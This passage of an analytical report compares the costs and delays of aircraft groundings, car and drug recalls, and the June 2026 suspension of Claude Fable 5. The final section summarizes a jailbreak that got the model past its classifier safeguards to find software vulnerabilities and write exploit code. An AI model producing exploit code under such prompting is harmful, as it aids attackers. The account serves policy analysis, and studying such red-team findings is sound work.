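Alaska's figure is its estimated loss, which Boeing repaid in cash. United's is how much it said the grounding reduced its quarterly earnings. Boeing's is the compensation it deducted from revenue. The three figures overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice. The daily rates assume that every aircraft was grounded for 20 days, although both airlines were still inspecting and returning jets into early February. With an average of 25 days, the rates would be around $100,000.

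Customers' claims for idle aircraft were a small part of Boeing's problems that year. The far bigger ones, including the FAA's limit on MAX production, came from doubts about its factories.

### The MD-11, from November 2025

FedEx reported the cost of the MD-11 grounding quarter by quarter, so the record is unusually detailed. The crash in Louisville killed three pilots and 12 people on the ground, according to WTOP News' *The MD-11 cargo planes like the one in last fall’s deadly UPS* (2026).

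The NTSB found fatigue cracks in a lug, a fitting that helps hold the pylon to the wing, and a fracture in the metal ring around the bearing inside the lug. FreightWaves' *FedEx’s MD-11 comeback to start with short cargo flight to Miami* reports that Boeing's engineers concluded the pylon was safe as long as the bearing did not break. They thickened the outer edge of the ring and removed a lubrication groove that had added stress. FedEx will fit a new bearing every 4,000 flights and inspect it every 450 flights.

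Installing the part was slow. FedEx had 29 MD-11s at 16 locations, including Singapore, Tokyo and Anchorage, and did not expect the FAA to let it fly them, even empty, to its own hangars. It planned to send six teams to remove the pylons where the aircraft stood and ship the pylons to Indianapolis or Memphis. Pilots needed three days of refresher training. FedEx's technicians had found no cracks in the bearings they removed, and only one bearing that had begun to separate.

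The grounding lasted longer than FedEx first expected. On 11 November 2025 its chief financial officer, John Dietrich, predicted relatively quick inspections, according to FreightWaves' *FedEx ‘highly confident’ grounded MD-11 aircraft will return to service*. By 18 December he expected the aircraft back in spring. The FAA approved the repair in early May, and FedEx resumed flights on 10 May with two aircraft, 183 days after the FAA's order. Four were flying by 23 June.

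In December, FedEx expected to spend $175 million working around the grounding during the peak season. The actual effect on adjusted operating income from December to February was $120 million, including lost revenue as well as higher costs (FedEx, 2026). Later articles still reported $175 million as the result. The grounding had already cost FedEx $25 million in the previous quarter, according to Airways, and Dietrich expected it to cost up to $55 million more between March and May.

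| Period | Effect on FedEx's operating income ($m) | Days grounded | Per aircraft per day ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–30 November 2025 | −25 | 23 | 37,000 |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | −120 | 90 | 46,000 |
| March to May 2026 (forecast) | up to −55 | 92 | up to 21,000 |

The daily rates assume 29 aircraft. Airways counted 28, which would raise each rate by about 4 percent.

FedEx filled the gap by hiring other carriers' aircraft, paying pilots overtime and moving its own planes around. That was expensive in December, when every parcel company wanted the same aircraft, and should have been much cheaper in spring. The $120 million cost was roughly 7 percent of what FedEx's main parcel business would otherwise have earned that quarter, and the company still called the season its most profitable.

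UPS instead retired its MD-11s before the end of 2025 and recorded an after-tax charge of $137 million for writing off the fleet, or about $5 million per aircraft (UPS, 2026). The charge covers the value the aircraft still had in UPS's accounts, but not the cost of getting through Christmas without them. To do that, UPS brought aircraft back from abroad, moved more parcels by road and leased extra planes, according to Intrinsic Alpha's transcript of its earnings call.

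Only part of UPS's charge for retiring its MD-11s is a cost of the grounding. UPS described the retirement as an acceleration of existing plans, and it already had replacements on order. Air Cargo News lists 15 Boeing 767 freighters due in 2026 and three in 2027. If UPS would soon have retired the MD-11s anyway, it lost only their last few years of use because of the grounding.

FedEx had less reason to give up its MD-11s. It had decided in March 2025 to keep them until 2032 instead of 2028, because demand for heavy freight was growing. It still retired five during the grounding, as part of a $23 million write-down of ten aircraft that it reported in June (FedEx, 2026). The third US operator, Western Global, had two MD-11s back in the air by June, flying military cargo to Europe, according to FreightWaves' *More FedEx MD-11 cargo jets return to service, others are retired*.

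As of December 2026, FedEx operates 29 MD-11s, most of which it had returned to service by 30 September. BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026) reports that the company still plans to retire them by 2032. One of the planes overran a runway in Miami in late November, and the NTSB is investigating.

### The Airbus A320 recall, November 2025

The recall of about 6,000 A320s covered far more aircraft than any of these groundings, but most could go back to earlier software. Airbus warned airlines on Friday 28 November 2025, and by Monday it had fewer than 100 aircraft left to modify.

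Neither Airbus nor the airlines have published a total cost, and the disruption varied by airline. Avianca, the Colombian airline, said the recall affected more than 70 percent of its fleet, and it stopped selling tickets for travel before 8 December. Other airlines worked through the night and cancelled few flights.

If the software had not had a safe earlier version, grounding 6,000 A320s would have cost airlines $144 million a day, based on United's cost of $24,000 per aircraft per day for its six 787s. The true cost would have been far higher, because United could cover for six aircraft with others from its large fleet, but airlines do not have thousands of spare jets.

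### The cases compared

The daily figures below are airlines' losses, except the MAX 9 figure, which is compensation paid by Boeing. None of the figures are adjusted for inflation.

| Case | Aircraft | Time on the ground | Cause | Fix | Best cost figure | Per aircraft per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, 1954 | Fewer than 20 | Original model never resumed airline service | Metal fatigue in the cabin | New, stronger model after 4½ years | None usable | n/a |
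| DC-10, 1979 | 138 in the US | 37 days | Pylon cracked during maintenance | Inspection and a changed procedure | Fall in the maker's share price | n/a |
| 787, 2013 | 50 | About 100 days | Batteries overheated, reason unknown | New battery and steel enclosure | United: about $11m to the end of March | $24,000 |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | About 400 | 616 days in the US | Flight-control software | New software and pilot training | Southwest and American: $1.37bn in 2019 | $80,000 |
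| 737 MAX 9, 2024 | 171 | 20 days to first flight | Missing bolts | Inspection and refitting | Boeing: $443m to customers | $130,000 |
| MD-11, 2025 | Nearly 60 in use | 183 days to first flight | Cracks in the engine mount | New bearing and repeat inspections | FedEx: $145m to the end of February | $44,000 |
| A320, 2025 | About 6,000 | Hours to days | One version of a flight-control computer | Earlier version | None published | n/a |

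### What drives the bill

Duration matters most for the total cost of a grounding, but the cost does not grow evenly with time. The MAX 9 grounding was the shortest of the four with a daily figure and had the highest daily rate. Alaska and United had sold tickets for flights they could no longer operate, and had no time to redraw their schedules. In 2019, airlines could plan months ahead without the MAX. Inflation accounts for part of the gap in rates, since $80,000 in 2019 was worth nearly $100,000 by 2024. FedEx's daily rate fell by more than half in the spring. The daily cost of a long grounding falls for an airline that can rearrange its flights, but the bill keeps growing for a manufacturer that continues to build aircraft it cannot deliver.

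The share of capacity lost in a grounding is hard to measure. The MD-11 made up about 4 percent of FedEx's fleet, which includes many small propeller aircraft, but nearly 8 percent of its 383 larger aircraft. FedEx's only other type that size was the 777. A 767 could not carry a full MD-11 load, so planners had to combine several flights. The MAX 9 was more than a quarter of Alaska's jets and less than a tenth of United's, yet their losses per aircraft were almost the same. Share may affect whether an airline can keep going, as with Avianca, more than it affects the cost of each idle aircraft.

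Spare aircraft help only if they are of a different type. FedEx kept spare MD-11s for breakdowns and busy periods, but the FAA's order grounded those too. Other aircraft, lorries and other companies' planes did help UPS and FedEx. Season also matters, because substitutes cost more when everyone is trying to hire them.

Knowing the cause shortens a grounding only when a fix is also available. Investigators found the cracks in the MD-11's engine mount within weeks, but Boeing still had to redesign the bearing and satisfy the FAA that the new one would hold. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB and FAA crash investigator, told reporters he was surprised the aircraft took so long to return. The 787 returned in half the time, although nobody knew why its batteries had failed, because Boeing could show that a battery fire would no longer endanger the aircraft. The MAX 9 and A320 returned fastest because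 airlines could restore something that already worked.

Continued production set the 2019 grounding apart. Idle factories and higher production costs made up more than half of Boeing's $20 billion bill. Boeing also kept building 787s during the 2013 grounding, but only a few a month for about three months, and it could deliver the backlog soon afterwards. The MD-11 has been out of production for about 25 years, so Boeing had no undelivered aircraft to store and no buyers to compensate for late ones. The costs of that grounding fell mainly on the airlines and their insurers.

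These cases cannot show how much each factor contributes, because only four have a daily cost and the differences between them have five or more plausible causes, which overlap. Nearly all the cost figures come from large US companies, and each company chose its own measure. FedEx reported its loss against the previous year, Southwest and American measured lost profit, and Boeing's MAX 9 figure reflects the concessions it agreed to make. The cases without a figure may well differ from those with one, since airlines rarely publish a loss too small to interest investors.

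The MD-11 allows the fairest comparison because FedEx measured the same aircraft in the same way in each period. But the daily cost per aircraft fell by more than half between winter and spring, and the spring figure is a forecast. Applying one grounding's daily cost per aircraft to another could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

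## Whether cost has delayed groundings and recalls

Costs this large give airlines, manufacturers and regulators a reason to delay a grounding. Showing that cost delayed a particular grounding is harder, because officials who acted late may instead have underestimated the danger. A rule for when to ground a fleet helps to distinguish delays caused by cost from those caused by underestimating the danger.

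### When stopping pays

Suppose a regulator suspects a flaw and can stop the fleet while engineers investigate. Let C be the cost of stopping for that period, H the harm the flaw would do over the same period if it is real, and p the probability that it is real. Carrying on costs pH on average, so stopping pays when

pH > C, or p > C/H

The withdrawal threshold, p*, is the ratio C/H. In an invented example, if a month's stoppage costs $20 million and a real flaw would do $200 million of harm in that month, p* is 10 percent. A regulator should then act when the probability of a flaw is just over 10 percent, even though most such suspicions will turn out to be wrong. If C is larger than H, the threshold exceeds 100 percent, and stopping costs more than the harm it would prevent even if the flaw is certain.

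The rule assumes that stopping prevents all the harm and that the investigation settles the matter by the end of the period. C and H both grow with the number of aircraft and the length of the stoppage, so neither fleet size nor duration should change the threshold much. "The repair is only weeks away" is therefore a weak argument for waiting, since the grounding would also last only weeks.

Few decision-makers bear the full cost of stopping or all of the harm. One who bears a share b of the cost of stopping and a share a of the harm will stop only when p exceeds bC/(aH). If b is 0.8 and a is 0.2, the 10 percent threshold in the example rises to 40 percent, and the decision-maker waits too long. If b is smaller than a, the decision-maker stops too soon. The share b can exceed 1 because sales lost to a competitor cost the maker more than they cost society.

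### The FAA's estimate after the Lion Air crash

Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Because of a faulty sensor, the flight computer registered the nose as too high, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed it down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. On 7 November the FAA told crews in an emergency directive to treat such an event as a runaway stabilizer, a failure they already had a procedure for. The directive did not mention MCAS, which most MAX pilots had never heard of.

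On 3 December the FAA estimated the remaining risk with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) gives the general formula:

fleet risk = expected number of malfunctions × probability that a malfunction ends in disaster × severity

FAA engineers first estimate how many crashes and deaths would occur over the fleet's remaining life if nobody fixed the problem. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths for the MAX. The agency must issue at least a directive for any result above 0.02. The FAA assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft.

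According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the estimate covered a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years and assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly when MCAS misfired. The FAA expected Boeing to have new software by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

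The estimate of 15 crashes, the best-known number in the affair, covers decades of flying by a fleet that mostly did not exist yet. The risk over the seven months from December to July was much smaller. Spread over 4,800 aircraft for 30 years each, 15.4 crashes come to about one per 9,400 aircraft-years (an aircraft-year is one aircraft flying for one year). Airlines had about 240 MAX jets at the time of the Lion Air crash and 387 by March, so on that trend an average of about 400 would have flown during those seven months. That is about 230 aircraft-years, which gives about a 2.4 percent chance of a second crash.

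The one-in-40 figure depends on how long the fleet would last. Good Morning America reported a fleet life of about 45 years, which would lower the chance to 1.6 percent. If the 30 years include the time Boeing would need to build all 4,800 aircraft, the average jet would fly for less than 30 years and the chance would be higher.

### Whether a grounding would have paid

At the $80,000 per aircraft per day that Southwest and American lost in 2019, grounding 400 aircraft for 210 days would have cost airlines about $6.7 billion. A second crash would have killed about 190 people. The Transportation Department then valued preventing a death at roughly $10 million, so the combined loss of the lives and the aircraft would have been valued at about $2 billion. On that narrow measure, preventing even a certain crash would not have justified the grounding.

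But a second crash would also force a grounding, as it did in March 2019. The social cost of that grounding to Boeing and the airlines was probably between $12 billion and $25 billion. If the grounding cost $20 billion, one more crash would do about $22 billion of harm. The table shows how the threshold changes with the share of crews who fail to recover.

| Crews who fail to recover | Chance of a second crash by July 2019 | Expected harm, H ($bn) | Threshold, C/H |
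|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (FAA's assumption) | 2% | 0.5 | Above 100%: never ground |
| 1 in 10 | 22% | 4.8 | Above 100%: never ground |
| 1 in 2 | 71% | 15.6 | 43% |

The benefits of grounding start to exceed its cost when about one crew in seven fails. Including the factory costs Boeing would have faced raises that threshold to between one in five and one in four. An early grounding might also have lasted past July, as the real one did, which would weaken the case for it further. But whether grounding was worthwhile depends far more on how often pilots fail than on the cost estimate.

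The FAA's figures were one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years and one crew in 100 failing to cope with a malfunction. If pilot error was the only step between a malfunction and a crash, they imply one malfunction per 94 aircraft-years. The fleet flew about 110 aircraft-years between the two crashes, so the figures implied that about one more crew would face a misfiring MCAS in that time and would almost certainly cope. One crew did face it, on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, and all 157 people on board died.

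### Why the FAA let the aircraft fly

The FAA accepted that the flaw was real but underestimated what it would do, so a low estimate of p does not explain the decision. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA Administrator after the grounding began, told a hearing in December 2019 that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air accident when it assessed the risk. In later written answers, he said the agency had known that a faulty sensor set off MCAS, and had already decided when it issued the November 2018 directive that the permanent fix would be a design change.

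The evidence on how often pilots would respond wrongly was poor. A figure like one in 100 can come from an engineer's judgment. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that for a different analysis he had asked several FAA pilots how often crews would respond wrongly. Their answers varied enormously, and he settled on one in 100 as reasonable. The National Academies found that the FAA's decision guidance used only single best estimates, without ranges. A range from one in 100 to one in two would have covered every answer in the table.

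Some evidence already pointed to a higher number. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. So one of the two crews known to have faced a misfiring MCAS had failed, although neither had the FAA's instructions. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to react within four seconds. Boeing told the House committee that it could find no record of sharing this result with the FAA.

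AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reported that critics at the 2019 hearing disputed that a crew could remember the directive and respond correctly within 10 seconds amid a "cacophony" of alarms. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, added that a misfiring MCAS would give pilots different cues from an ordinary runaway stabilizer, which would slow their diagnosis.

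The FAA also made its risk estimate before it understood MCAS. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the agency's certification engineers reviewed the system in detail only after the Lion Air crash. According to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, they began asking Boeing detailed questions in early January 2019, a month after the estimate. In mid-February, Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, and his colleagues were still telling members of Congress that the crash was a "one-off". Bahrami later told investigators that what the FAA had learned about MCAS had not seriously alarmed him, because the cockpit's design relied on pilots to intervene.

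Only the FAA Administrator can ground an aircraft type, and the agency's engineers have no set risk level at which to recommend a grounding. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether anyone in senior management had seen the TARAM result. Bahrami said he was unfamiliar with its details.

There is no direct evidence that cost swayed the FAA. The TARAM formula does not include cost, and the committee published no record of officials weighing airline losses against lives. But the FAA refused to hand over its internal messages about the analysis and declined to discuss it with the National Academies, so the lack of such a record is weak evidence that cost played no role.

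Cost probably did affect the assumption about pilots. Dan Carey, then president of the pilots' union at American Airlines, testified that Boeing had designed the MAX to feel like earlier 737s so that airlines would spend little on retraining. On 30 January 2019 Boeing proposed the lightest form of training on MCAS, which pilots could complete by reading. Admitting that ordinary crews might fail would have undermined both one of the aircraft's selling points and the FAA's reason for letting the fleet fly.

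Boeing's mid-2019 charges implied that a short grounding would cost it around $8 billion, against about $20 billion for the real one. Boeing would therefore have gained from an early grounding if it had put the chance of a second crash above 40 percent, which corresponds to about one crew in five failing. That threshold is close to the one for society as a whole, so if Boeing had foreseen its own losses, it would have had about as much reason to ground the aircraft as society did. The company instead delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the crashes while it worked towards a 12 April target for the new software.

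### Who grounded the MAX first

| March 2019 | Decisions after the Ethiopian Airlines crash |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China grounds the type. The FAA tells other countries that it can keep flying. |
| 12 March | Britain, France, Germany, Australia, Singapore and others ground it, and the EU's agency extends the ban across the bloc. At 6:10 p.m. the FAA states that it has no basis for doing the same. |
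| 13 March | Canada grounds it. The FAA follows at 3 p.m. |

The airlines' losses cannot explain this order of groundings. Chinese airlines had 97 MAX jets and US airlines had 74, yet China acted first. The United States differed in being Boeing's home. China had no stake in Boeing's profits and was in a trade dispute with Washington, and Europe is home to Airbus, which stood to gain. In the rule, b was smaller for China and Europe than for the United States.

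The regulators also differed in how much evidence they wanted. European and Asian authorities acted because the two crashes looked similar. The FAA wanted data linking the crashes, and officials "expressed frustration" that others had not waited, according to the Transportation Department inspector general's 2023 findings, as quoted in *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*.

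FAA engineers disagreed about whether to wait. Some had suggested a grounding because the crashes looked alike, and one drafted an analysis putting the risk of death at 13 times the agency's standard, Airliner Watch (2023) reported. The draft never reached managers for review because detailed flight data were lacking. But early reports of the aircraft's configuration had suggested that MCAS might not be involved, according to the inspector general's finding quoted by AVweb.

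That doubt ended on the morning of 13 March. Investigators in Ethiopia had found a flap actuator in the retracted position, and MCAS works only when the wing flaps are retracted. Boeing showed Bahrami this evidence along with overlaid flight traces from the two crashes. He walked to the acting Administrator's office and told him they had to ground the fleet. The speed of that decision suggests that the FAA held off that week because it wanted data, not because it was reluctant to bear the cost. The episode also shows how much the agency depended on the manufacturer for information. CNN (2023) reported that the inspector general found the FAA's wait had "aligned with its typical processes", which he called outdated.

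The three-day delay was much less risky than flying the MAX through the winter. By then the MAX had crashed twice in roughly 260 aircraft-years. At that rate, flying 74 US aircraft for three more days carried about a one-in-200 chance of another crash, if the causes were the same. Grounding them for those days would have cost airlines about $18 million, while the expected deaths and damage from flying them came to about $10 million, not counting the wider effects of a third crash. Reasonable people could disagree about those odds, but few would have accepted the risk of the previous four months if they had known how often crews would fail.

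### What a recall costs the company that orders it

One aircraft type gives little idea of how often cost delays a withdrawal. Economists have studied many car and drug recalls, usually through share prices. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman (1985) ran event studies on recalls from the late 1960s to the early 1980s and found that shareholders lost far more than the cost of repairing or destroying the faulty products. Competitors' shareholders also lost money.

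If they are right, a recall costs a company far more than the repair bill, which raises bC and gives the company a strong reason to delay. A large penalty also encourages companies to make safe products. It works against safety only once a defect exists and the company has to decide whether to disclose it.

George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly (1988) reexamined the car data in the same journal. They found errors in the sample, including recalls whose dates overlapped with other news about the same company. After correcting these errors, they found little evidence that recalls reduced the share price of either the maker or its rivals. Brad Barber and Masako Darrough (1996) studied American and Japanese carmakers from 1973 to 1992 and did find share-price losses.

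The disagreement is partly about what a share price can show. As with the DC-10, investors often learn of the danger before the announcement, and a recall smaller than they feared can raise the share price. These studies therefore measure the added effect of a recall announcement better than they measure the cost of the defect. A manager deciding whether to reveal a defect that nobody outside the company knows about faces the cost of the defect, which is larger.

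*Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?*, by Meike Eilert, Satish Jayachandran and colleagues (2017), measured how long carmakers took to issue a recall after the US car safety regulator opened an investigation. It covered 381 investigations between 1999 and 2012. Carmakers took longer when the defect was more severe, though the pattern was weaker for brands with a strong reputation for reliability or with recent severe recalls. Delay also hurt carmakers' share prices.

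A company that compared harm with cost as the rule prescribes would recall its most dangerous products fastest. The opposite pattern suggests that companies give heavy weight to their own costs, since a severe defect brings more lawsuits and worse publicity. But severe defects may be harder to diagnose, and companies may dispute the evidence more when more depends on it. The sample also leaves out defects that carmakers fixed before any investigation began, and they may have acted fastest in those cases.

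### The GM ignition switch and Vioxx

General Motors took about a decade to recall cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags. Engineers knew about the stalling by 2005 and considered several remedies, one of which would have added less than a dollar to the cost of each car, but rejected them all because none made an acceptable business case. GM began its recall in February 2014 and eventually covered about 2.6 million cars with the original defect. Its compensation fund linked 124 deaths to the switch and paid victims and families about $595 million. GM also paid a $900 million criminal penalty.

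A better switch would have cost 90 cents a car, or less than $3 million across the whole fleet. No sensible estimate of the harm would have justified saving that money. But Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to investigate, found that its engineers had classed stalling as an inconvenience to customers because they did not realize the airbags would fail. He found no evidence that any employee had knowingly traded safety for cost. GM weighed a tiny cost against a harm it thought was close to zero, and nobody revised that judgment as people died. The last part of the delay is harder to excuse, because GM admitted in 2015 that some of its staff had known of the safety defect since the spring of 2012, about 20 months before the recall.

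Cost could more easily have influenced Merck, which sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999. A trial of about 8,000 patients, published in November 2000, found several times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with naproxen, an older drug. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. Peter Jüni and colleagues (2004) later pooled the trials and concluded that the danger was clear by the end of 2000. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes with the drug than with a placebo.

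Vioxx sales were about $2.5 billion in 2003, so Merck stood to lose a great deal by withdrawing the drug. Society stood to lose much less, because most patients could switch to another painkiller, though some would have suffered more stomach bleeding. Merck also paid for only a small part of the harm, since heart attacks are common and a patient could rarely prove that the drug had caused one. It settled most claims for $4.85 billion. David Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The settlement was therefore about $35,000 to $55,000 per case, well below any reasonable value for the harm of a heart attack, which is often fatal.

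With b above 1 and a far below it, the rule predicts a long delay. The timing is consistent with that prediction, but also with honest error. Merck withdrew Vioxx within about a week of learning the placebo-trial results, without an order from the regulator. Early in 2005 a panel of outside advisers narrowly voted that the drug could return to the market. Scientific uncertainty gave Merck a respectable argument for the conclusion that also suited it financially, much as the pilot procedure did for Boeing.

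### Withdrawals that cost did not delay

Several expensive withdrawals came quickly. Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles of Tylenol in October 1982, within a week of the news that someone had killed seven people in the Chicago area by poisoning capsules. The company was not responsible for the poison, and the recall cost more than $100 million. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX 9 the day after the panel blew out, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*, though nobody had died and the daily cost per aircraft was the highest of any grounding with a published figure.

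The MD-11 is a better comparison with the Lion Air crash. The FAA grounded it four days after one accident, before anyone knew the cause, whereas after Lion Air the agency had a good idea of the cause and let the 737 MAX keep flying. No pilot procedure could have kept the MD-11's engine attached, so officials had nothing to rely on while they waited. They were also deciding six years after the MAX scandal, when they still remembered the political damage from acting late.

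The FAA could act fast before that scandal too. In January 2013 it grounded the 787, a new model that Boeing was still building, nine days after the first of two battery failures, neither of which killed anyone. But only six of the planes belonged to a US airline. Fleet size should not matter under the rule, because a larger fleet raises the harm along with the cost, but it also means that more companies complain.

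Regulators still do not always act quickly. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reported that the inspector general wanted the FAA to do more about a 737 MAX engine device that twice filled aircraft with smoke in 2023. People inside the agency had disagreed over how to handle the device.

The quick withdrawals are limited as evidence because they involved either small fleets (the MD-11 and 787) or a remedy that airlines could apply within hours or weeks (the 737 MAX 9 and Airbus A320). The closest case to a fast grounding of a large fleet with no remedy in sight is the DC-10 in 1979, when the FAA grounded 138 aircraft 12 days after the Chicago crash. The 737 MAX fleet in December 2018 was about twice that size and growing by more than 30 aircraft a month.

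## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The closest AI has come to a fast grounding was in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for every user three days after launching it. No public account describes any harm from it before then. The US government believed that users could get around the model's safeguards.

### The dates

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of organizations doing defensive cybersecurity work under a programme called Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to everyone else and used classifiers (smaller AI systems) to check requests and answers for signs of hacking and other dangerous uses. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), twice the price of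 Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. Subscribers on paid plans could use it at no extra charge until 22 June.

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic on the evening of Friday 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that export controls apply to a particular product, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too.

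The shutdown took about four hours. Anthropic posted its status notice at 8:50 p.m. Eastern time, three and a half hours after the order, according to a copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26 p.m., Amazon's cloud service, AWS, told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. AI Central's *Grounded* reports that requests to either model were failing by 9:59 p.m.

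Reports differ on when the models came back and how long they were unavailable. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gave two weeks; McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, gave 19 days; and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* gave three weeks. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) corrected its report that Fable 5 had returned on 18 June. Anthropic's notices are consistent and resolve both questions.

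| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide on its own services |

The controls therefore lasted 18 days and Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19, almost as long as the 737 MAX 9 was grounded in 2024. Some customers waited longer. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to restore the model on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds "as quickly as possible", but gave no date.

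### The disputed jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Amazon researchers found one for Fable 5, and their report on it reached the government. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

Amazon's role is unclear, and nothing public shows that it asked for the suspension. Reuters reported that the company had raised concerns that helped bring the issue to policymakers, according to Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*. Amazon stood to lose money from a suspension because it sells Claude through its cloud and is taking shares in Anthropic.

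The government's case has come out mainly through officials' remarks and press reports, because the letter gave no details of the danger. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, claimed on 13 June that Anthropic had "refused to fix" the jailbreak and that the problem was "easily resolved". Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reported that the company had brushed off White House concerns about Fable 5's safeguards. According to Bove, Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take the model off the market voluntarily.

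Officials may also have worried about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Business Standard, citing a Semafor report, wrote that the White House acted partly because a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities this way. That fear explains an order against foreign nationals better than the jailbreak does, since an American could use a jailbreak just as well. But the government lifted the order once Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak, which suggests that the jailbreak mattered too.

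Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding from the start. On 12 June it stated that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. It also objected that the government had acted without a transparent legal process. In a later account, the company conceded more by mentioning the exploit code, which it had not done in its first statement. But it also reported that every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

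That test matters more than whether the jailbreak worked, which nobody now disputes. If an attacker could get the same help from a cheaper model that stayed on sale, then H, the harm that suspending Fable 5 prevented, was close to zero. This evidence is limited because Anthropic ran the test itself, on the one technique in the Amazon report. The test doesn't rule out a worse, undiscovered jailbreak, although the company reported that thousands of hours of testing before the launch had not found a general one.

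The fix was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic sends those to Opus 4.8 instead. This inconvenience to users will continue, and it results from the fix rather than the suspension, like the pilot training that followed the MAX grounding.

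### What customers lost

Software that requested Fable 5 by name got a 404 "not found" error with a message pointing to Opus 4.8. An application with no backup stopped working until somebody changed the model name. For a programmer using the model directly, that might take minutes. A company that had built a product on Fable 5 would also want to check that Opus 4.8 gave good enough answers.

Many had in effect already started that check. Since launch, Anthropic had been passing requests on sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity and biology from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, so anything built on Fable 5 had to handle some answers from the older model.

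The companies that resell Claude also kept the older models running. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across all products of Copilot, its coding assistant, but kept Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 available. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, according to its post, which traeai (2026) reproduced. AWS told customers they could keep using every other model. IsDown, which collects such notices, listed the incident as minor for both Anthropic and AWS.

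Customers had to decide whether to adapt to another model without knowing how long the suspension would last. In mid-June, prediction markets put the chance of a return in the United States by 1 July at roughly 58 to 67 percent. Spending money to adapt made sense for firms that expected the suspension to last months, but much less sense for those that expected it to end within days. Some firms must have guessed wrong, but nobody has counted them.

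Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned that companies that had built the model into their own systems might need controls on any internal tool or autonomous agent that sent text to an export-controlled model, because use by a foreign employee or contractor could itself count as an export. Companies would have faced this additional work even if Anthropic had restored the model for Americans alone.

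When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic included it in paid plans until 7 July, for up to half of each user's weekly limit, but its notice announced no refunds. After that date, subscribers had to buy usage credits to use the model. Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026) relayed complaints from Reddit that Anthropic had promised two weeks and delivered about ten days. Seven of those days were capped at half the weekly limit, so subscribers got the equivalent of six or seven full days out of 14, assuming the original offer had no such cap. However, they had paid nothing extra for the promotion and kept the rest of their subscription throughout.

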